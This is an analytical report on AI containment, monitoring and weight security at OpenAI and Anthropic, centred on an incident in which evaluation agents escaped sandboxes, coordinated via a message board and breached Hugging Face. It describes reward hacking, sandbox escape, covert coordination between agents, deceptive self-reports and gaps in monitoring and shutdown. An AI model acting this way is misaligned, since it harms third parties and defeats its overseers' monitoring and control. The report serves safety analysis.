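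OpenAI's security monitoring did not identify the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, six days after the main intrusion had ended, it flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff connected this activity to the attack only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert identified the improvised message board, but the leaders handling the outage a week later did not know about it. The leaders repaired the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online within about a day.

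### Why the usual safeguards did not apply

Most safeguards that developers describe publicly, such as filters and account checks, sit between a model and its customers. In this case the user was OpenAI, which had switched off the filters because testing a model that refuses to attack anything shows little about how well it could attack.

Release decisions didn't help either, because OpenAI had no plan to release the main model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold. This made sense if the main danger was misuse by someone outside the company, but it didn't cover models below that threshold that could do harm by themselves during a test.

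OpenAI's products also have protections against a model's own bad behaviour, including standing instructions, the software that runs the agent, and an automatic reviewer that checks its actions. None of these was in place for the test. OpenAI later found that ExploitGym agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's existing instructions and software. However, testing with these protections on might underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do, so OpenAI can't simply leave them all on.

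OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and they did not cover the evaluations in which the incident occurred. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend than the absence of filters, because a cyber test has to let the model attack its assigned target, but a company can monitor the test without restraining the model.

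OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but the incident is a favourable test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with it in mind. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and nobody acted on the June 27 alert.

### OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour

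OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four things: cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

The cheating was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The agents searched other companies' systems for the answers to ExploitGym. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the main model's training runs. Training had then reinforced this behaviour, presumably because it sometimes worked.

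Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Many had already found the correct answers by cheating but kept hacking for days because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

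Communication between agents made this much worse. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and 13. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from training that taught agents to work in teams. Agents shared what they found, divided up the work and influenced one another's decisions. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

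Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". So their training had given them some restraint, but unreliable restraint is of limited use in a group this large. If 99% of 1,200 agents had declined, 12 would still have gone ahead, and the rest would have had access to anything they found.

OpenAI is changing its training to address these causes. It rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and for stopping or asking for help, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This should reduce the same kind of behaviour, though OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. The company also has to avoid teaching models to give up too easily, since agents are useful largely because they persist. Containment and monitoring are still necessary because nobody can yet show that such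 training has worked completely.

### Monitoring, and the failure in September

In August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system that works in stages, like Anthropic's biology filters. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

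If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test.

At first, OpenAI required this monitoring for any training or evaluation that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It soon extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

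The 20% of extra computing that OpenAI reports is relative to the computing used to run the monitored models, and it varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computing is monitored, so outsiders cannot work out the system's overall cost. If the system covered half of the computing OpenAI uses to run models, the overhead would be about 10% of that total. The expense is substantial, but a competitor would struggle to argue that it could not afford it.

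In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, connects the delay with American lawmakers' calls for AI "kill switches".

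The monitors did what had been missing in July, but stopping the model was now the weak point. It took two and a half hours, while the August rule gives staff only 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alarm. That is a long time for such a model to be loose, because Greenblatt found that agents in July had developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it dealt with the problem.

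### Control Room and Microsoft's external brake

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every workload in which the company runs a model for research, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

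Keeping everything in one system may be as valuable as the speed, because a company can't stop a model quickly if it doesn't know everywhere the model is running. After the July incident, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by July 23. It then found another saved version of a model from that family still in use and shut it down on July 29.

The 35-second limit starts only after the decision to stop the model. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to judge it, the model could keep going for an hour before the limit applies. Automatic stopping therefore probably matters more than the time limit. EconoTimes reports that if a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system now alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them.

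Automatic pauses suit events that software can recognise with little doubt. A model that connects to a forbidden address has clearly broken a rule, but one that looks through unusual files may be cheating or may only be doing its task thoroughly. Pausing automatically in ambiguous cases would interrupt a lot of legitimate research, and staff who see too many false alarms may raise the alarm threshold. OpenAI has not published its monitors' error rates, so it is difficult to judge how much the company can safely automate.

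Microsoft has proposed a brake that people control from outside the AI system. The July incident is a good argument for it, because agents obtained administrator access to part of the infrastructure they ran on. A stop button that depends on the same accounts and computers may fail when someone needs it. A separate mechanism that cuts the system's power or network connection would be harder for a model to interfere with.

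Control Room partly achieves this, since OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail. It is separate from the model, but it still belongs to OpenAI. An independent body with its own means of stopping a training run would be less influenced by the cost of interrupting it. But that body would also know less about what normal activity looks like, so it might stop harmless work or hesitate in a real emergency. Attackers would also want to take control of its stopping mechanism.

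A brake is also useful only if someone notices a reason to use it. While agents were breaking into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew, so an external brake would have made no difference unless its operator had better information than OpenAI did.

### Training without internet access

OpenAI's most basic change is to train its models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as building an "offline world" surrounded by several layers of isolation. The aim is that a flaw in one program should no longer be enough to let a model escape. OpenAI has also removed shared services that an agent might take over. For high-risk work, it uses two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the whole computing cluster.

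Of everything OpenAI has added, this comes closest to inherently safe design because it limits what a badly behaved model can do even if no monitor notices and no employee responds. However, testing does not guarantee that it will work, since OpenAI had also tested the sandbox that failed in July.

OpenAI therefore had its strongest models try to break the new environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Such tests are useful because they find problems before training resumes, and they are much better evidence of security than a design document. They can't show that no flaws remain, particularly since a later model may be better at finding them than the models that did the testing. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to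 breach.

Just after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume, prioritizing safety and alignment research. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI also paused some training altogether. It refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no figure.

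Containment cannot be the only safeguard, because a model that never uses real systems is of little use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the offline rule applies to the research stage. OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions before employees may use it elsewhere in the company. After that, employees can give it access to the internet and company systems.

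At this second stage, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's training and on monitoring. The model may have access to valuable code and credentials, and it has not yet had the additional testing that precedes public release. A developer that uses its newest models to write software and do research will want to reach this stage as early as possible. The tests used to decide whether a model can leave the research environment are therefore at least as important as the barriers around that environment, and outsiders know less about the tests.

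### Safety documentation before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

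OpenAI's guidelines cover training for good behaviour, containment, monitoring and who may stop a training run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

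If a serious alert goes unanswered for too long, training must pause automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when it discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. It must keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and give auditors enough access to check the safety case.

These rules might well have helped if they had applied earlier. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 after fixing the particular flaws it had found. If it had been required to explain in writing why the agents were still contained, someone could have asked what the agents had been doing, and the team that noticed the problem in May might have been able to answer. This is speculative, but the failure happened partly because information did not reach the people making the decisions, and a compulsory review addresses that problem.

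The individual veto is a sensible choice because one worried reviewer can't be outvoted. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and a head of research has strong reasons to want a training run to continue. In the guidelines, OpenAI tries to counter this by making leaders responsible for safety in their performance reviews. Whether that is enough will depend on how often reviewers use the veto and what happens to those who do. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so there is no track record yet.

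### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders have better evidence about the incident than about the changes that followed. OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Six days is a short time to investigate an incident involving about 1,200 agents, but outside researchers have rarely had this kind of access, and it means the public does not have to rely on OpenAI alone for an account of how the agents behaved.

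Hugging Face's own investigation separately supports OpenAI's findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files, and its logs contained the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but as a paid contractor, CrowdStrike is less independent than Hugging Face.

The new safeguards have had no comparable public examination. The 35-second limit, the claim that monitoring covers all internal uses with tools, and the results of the escape tests all come from OpenAI. An outside evaluator could check several of these without seeing any secret methods. For instance, without warning the staff on duty, it could start a harmless job designed to break a rule and time how long OpenAI takes to notice and stop it.

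Legal action may reveal more. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state says were at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, and it wants a court to order safeguards. The count does not show how serious each incident was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that the company updates, calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has identified. Employees can suggest more incidents for publication, but an internal OpenAI group settles disagreements about whether to disclose them.

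### What other developers have disclosed

Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR itself has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

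Anthropic has also disclosed that its biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. The danger there was human misuse rather than a model escaping, but in both cases a company had a working safeguard and failed to apply it to one of the ways people inside or close to the company used its models. Both companies learned the extent of the problem by searching old records.

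These disclosures don't allow a fair comparison of how well each company contains its models. A developer that monitors everything will find more incidents than one that monitors little, and it will look worse if it publishes them. OpenAI has released a long technical report and now faces a lawsuit, which may make its competitors more reluctant to publish similar reports.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent investigation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the firms that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control. A legal duty to report escapes would fit well with both proposals. It would have to define an escape the same way for every company and cover models still in training, since a rule limited to released products would have missed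 the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

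## Protecting model weights from state-backed theft

Containment should stop a model from escaping a company's systems, but developers also have to stop people from copying its weights. Theft defeats most other safeguards, because they either run on the developer's servers or can be removed by a thief who trains the model further.

After model weights are stolen, the developer can't cut off the thief's access as it could with a misused account. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out. It could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights.

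The harm from stolen weights depends on who steals them. In 2025, Anthropic argued that theft adds little to the risk of novices making biological weapons, because that risk comes mainly from many people having an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft. This seems right unless the thief publishes the weights. But a state has the hardware to run a frontier model and experts who know what to ask it. It could use the model for cyberattacks, weapons research or building better AI, and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

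### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the think tank RAND, introduced the usual scale for weight security. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
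| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Protection against states therefore starts at SL4. The difference between SL4 and SL5 is largely how much a state wants the weights. A state that wants them badly enough can spend years recruiting an employee or tamper with equipment before the company receives it.

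To protect weights from the strongest states, Nevo and colleagues recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. They also wanted new hardware that would let people use a model without being able to read its weights. They judged that this level of security, SL5, was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A company can't see classified intelligence about how a foreign agency breaks in, and it has much less power than a government to investigate its staff and suppliers.

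The scale may already be somewhat out of date because it measures attackers by people, time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the Zero Energy test network cost only about $50. If models can do much of a skilled team's work, a criminal group may be able to attempt what only a state could in 2024. Defenders have these models too, so theft has not necessarily become easier overall. But a company that could stop crime syndicates in 2024 can't assume that the same defences would still work.

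### What companies can stop now

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* includes the company's statement that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers.

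Among other controls, two people must approve any access to the weights, and computers may run only approved software. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to place fake weights in its systems to detect anyone who accessed them.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which works well in principle because weights are far larger than a model's answers. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team far longer to notice. The thief might still compress the files, find a connection without a limit or carry a disk out of the building. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of its ten listed controls, so outsiders can't tell how well this control covers such cases.

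Anthropic expects weight security to get harder. It is adding data centres run by different providers, some more secure than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and better filters also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, so progress on other mitigations may increase the need for weight security.

Other developers have not claimed they can stop the strongest states either. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which would be roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for its first thresholds in biology and cyberattack, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommended levels are targets, and neither company's document lets an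 outsider check what security it has achieved.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that language and separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both lists as they stand in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of early December.

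| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that the product and stolen weights do not make catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 |
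| Sabotage important systems that rely on it | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security research, monitor AI development closely and publish findings for outside review | The same argument for groups backed by leading states, probably with security around SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

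SL4 now appears only in the right-hand column. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised about this level of protection for more dangerous models, regardless of what other companies did.

Under the recommendations, the security a developer needs also depends on politics, because it must stop the strongest plausible attacker not covered by a credible system of safety rules. If two countries agreed to such rules and enforced them, their developers would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. An agreement between governments could therefore partly replace expensive security, but only if each side could verify the other's compliance.

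Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the logic of if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, summarises a further reason for the change, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a very expensive security programme or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky also stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and said that levels such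 as SL5 are not currently possible.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional, and that Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise to pause was binding.

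### The moonshot security projects

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates, to keep up pressure on itself. The company grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, though the goals are not firm commitments. The most ambitious were "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows how they developed.

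In February 2026, Anthropic listed seven candidate projects, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even the company's researchers would use models only through a controlled interface, without direct access to the weights. By April, it had chosen two others.

One was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and only a few tightly controlled remote connections. Its main purpose was to find out how much this would slow researchers down. Anthropic set a deadline of May 15 for a list of the necessary components and a cost estimate, then moved it to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. The company also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

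In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun putting some of the controls into production. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon. This is progress, but a finished model is easier to isolate than research, in which many people constantly change code and move data. Anthropic did little work on the matching physical security, and its public roadmap doesn't say how much productivity was lost. That figure would be very useful to other companies and to governments. If extreme security slows research by 10%, a developer could perhaps adopt it alone, but at 50% it almost certainly would not.

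The other project aimed to prove that a given output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its production systems. It also began digitally signing all internal traffic of model output, and the signatures have already caught one very rare, harmless error. This work addresses tampering more than theft. A check on the weights should expose an attacker who secretly altered a model to serve their own goals, but it would not detect someone who only copied the weights, because copying leaves them unchanged.

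Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" both goals and took them off the roadmap. It also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to that list. These improvements may do more to prevent theft than a moonshot would, since an attacker needs only one weak point.

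The roadmap's clearest success was in testing filters. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with human hackers on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took one to two days, whereas the human contests lasted weeks or months. Anthropic finished this work ahead of schedule, which suggests that published goals work well for problems one company can solve with its own staff and models.

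### Risk Reports and the threshold Anthropic has now met

Version 3 also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, and must explain why the benefits of proceeding justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

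The August report disclosed that an employee's AI agent had started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and that one of these deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitoring covered these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. An agent with that kind of access could also help someone steal weights. Anthropic aims to make major progress by January 1, 2027 towards keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models.

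Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic has revealed much that it did not have to. But Anthropic still writes them and chooses what to redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why outside access matters. After seeing a private version of the report and other unpublished data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

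That threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by AI doing the research. Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

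In an IPO filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 itself to have reached the threshold. Using forecasts makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. However, Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

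Anthropic has therefore reached the point where it recommends roughly SL4 security for every frontier developer. Three months earlier, it acknowledged that it did not protect against sophisticated state attackers. The roadmap had treated early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for AI this capable, and the main security goal is not due until July 2027.

### Whether Anthropic was right to loosen the commitment

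On a sympathetic reading, Anthropic stopped promising what it could not deliver alone. Williams and Freund identify three options it had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote to escape, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, since a company relying on the footnote would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, but they came to view it more favourably, mainly because of the roadmap and the Risk Reports. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection.

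There is a good argument that weight security needs collective action. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 59%. It falls to 50% if one company cuts its own risk to 2%, and to 8% if all four do. One company's effort reduces the total risk even less if the thief can choose the easiest target.

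On a critical reading, Anthropic loosened its commitments when they became inconvenient. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Before that, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Nine months later Anthropic moved SL4 to the list of recommendations, and less than nine months after that it met a threshold where SL4 would have applied. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would draw nearly as much public attention as a pause.

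The November declaration is consistent with both readings. Karnofsky's argument implies that Anthropic would be more candid about thresholds once candour became less burdensome, and it did declare this one early, based on forecasts. A critic can reply that the declaration was easy because it no longer obliged the company to do the hardest thing. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such risks, so the filing is weak evidence about what the new policy achieved.

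The case for collective action is stronger for pausing than for security. A company that pauses stops advancing while its rivals continue, whereas one that spends more on security only slows down, and it protects its own most valuable property. If it has the best model, its weights are the ones most worth stealing, so protecting them helps even when competitors are careless. Anthropic could reasonably have dropped the pause and still committed to a date or a minimum budget for reaching SL4. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that it promise minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals.

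Even if every developer agreed to meet SL5, they would probably still need intelligence agencies to share what they know about attackers and help vet people and equipment. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve its problem, it should campaign harder for such regulation. Anthropic has since published a policy framework that includes government power to block dangerous deployments, and it plans further proposals on outside evaluators and the pace of development. None of these would by itself give a developer the security help RAND thought necessary.

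Version 3 keeps some commitments to delay. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither commitment covers the case where several companies are close together and one is careless, although that is probably when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic can still choose to wait, and in late 2026 it delayed training its next model, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported.

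## Delaying training and release

A developer whose filters or security are not yet good enough can also delay training or releasing a model. Unlike other mitigations, delay does not itself make a model less dangerous, but it gives people time to improve the safeguards or repair the systems the model could attack. Its value therefore depends on how they use that time and on whether a competitor releases a comparable model before they finish.

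OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in four ways in 2026. One way involved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

| Form of delay | What the company puts off | Risks it mainly reduces | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Further training of an unfinished model | Loss of control inside the company | OpenAI halted training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 |
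| Postponing the next run | The existence of the new model | Theft and loss of control | Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January at the earliest |
| Withholding a finished model | Customers' access | Misuse, and bad behaviour while working for customers | OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 |
| Waiting before AI research | The model's help in building its successors | Automated AI research | Anthropic will wait 14 days after training |

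People easily confuse delaying a model's training with delaying its release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the new model's public release, but Anthropic had postponed its pretraining. The difference matters because a model withheld from customers already exists, so thieves can copy it and employees can run it, while delaying training postpones both dangers.

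### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled Astra 6.1

On August 7, OpenAI announced a pause in some internal work with Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the pause covered only activities that did not yet meet new requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. This gave each team a good reason to fix its own setup, because it could then resume work. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, so the pause cannot have delayed the model for long.

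Muncaster quotes two security executives who were unimpressed. John Strand pointed out that AI companies had spent more than a year warning that safeguards were needed but hadn't put them in place themselves. Nick Mo argued that criminals already use open-weight models with the refusals removed, so limits on legitimate customers only make defence harder. Mo's objection to restricting customers is fair, but the August pause was mostly about what Astra might do inside OpenAI. Criminals' access to other models doesn't reduce the risk from a poorly contained Astra.

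In September, OpenAI halted training again after an automatic shutdown failed. During that halt, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company would not release Astra 6.1. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell people what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model should stay within the limits of its task, but that one that is too careful about this may give up as soon as it meets difficulty.

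Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of what users might do with it. OpenAI withheld Astra 6.1 because of the model's own conduct, which no check on customers would have fixed. The decision seems to have set OpenAI back fairly little, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by December. A company that produces a new version every month or two loses little by skipping a bad one, but the resulting delay is also short. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop employees from using the model, which can still do harm from inside the company, as in the Hugging Face incident.

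### What Anthropic postponed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced several delays at the company. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and weight security than it had at the time. It therefore postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this.

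Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found inadequate for more capable models. It had already limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both restrictions resemble Karnofsky's if-then commitments because they last until a safeguard is ready.

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic is using the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. But six weeks is short compared with the work to be done, because Anthropic's target date for most of its planned security improvements is July 2027.

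Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that delays.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A record of how Anthropic used its computing power before and after November would settle the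 question. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have employee-like access to the company's models, so they may be well placed to ask for one.

### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most half a day for each week of delay.

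The main assumption is that other research continues. Anthropic postponed one very large training run but not its smaller experiments, so its researchers can keep finding better methods and improving existing models. A run that starts in January can use what they learned in December, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. The error could be larger if progress depends more on the biggest training runs, and less on small experiments, than the simulation assumes.

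Competition can also limit how much one developer's delay slows the whole field. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability four weeks before its closest competitor. If Anthropic is delayed by six weeks, the competitor gets there first, and the capability arrives only four weeks later than it would have. If the two companies had been level, the delay would not have postponed the capability at all.

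Anthropic would still have the full six weeks to prepare. Nobody can steal its next model before the model exists, so the delay would give the company more time to secure its systems and work out how to train the model to behave well. A delay that barely slows the field can therefore make one developer's model safer, but it doesn't protect against a careless competitor with the same capability.

### Slowing research done by AI

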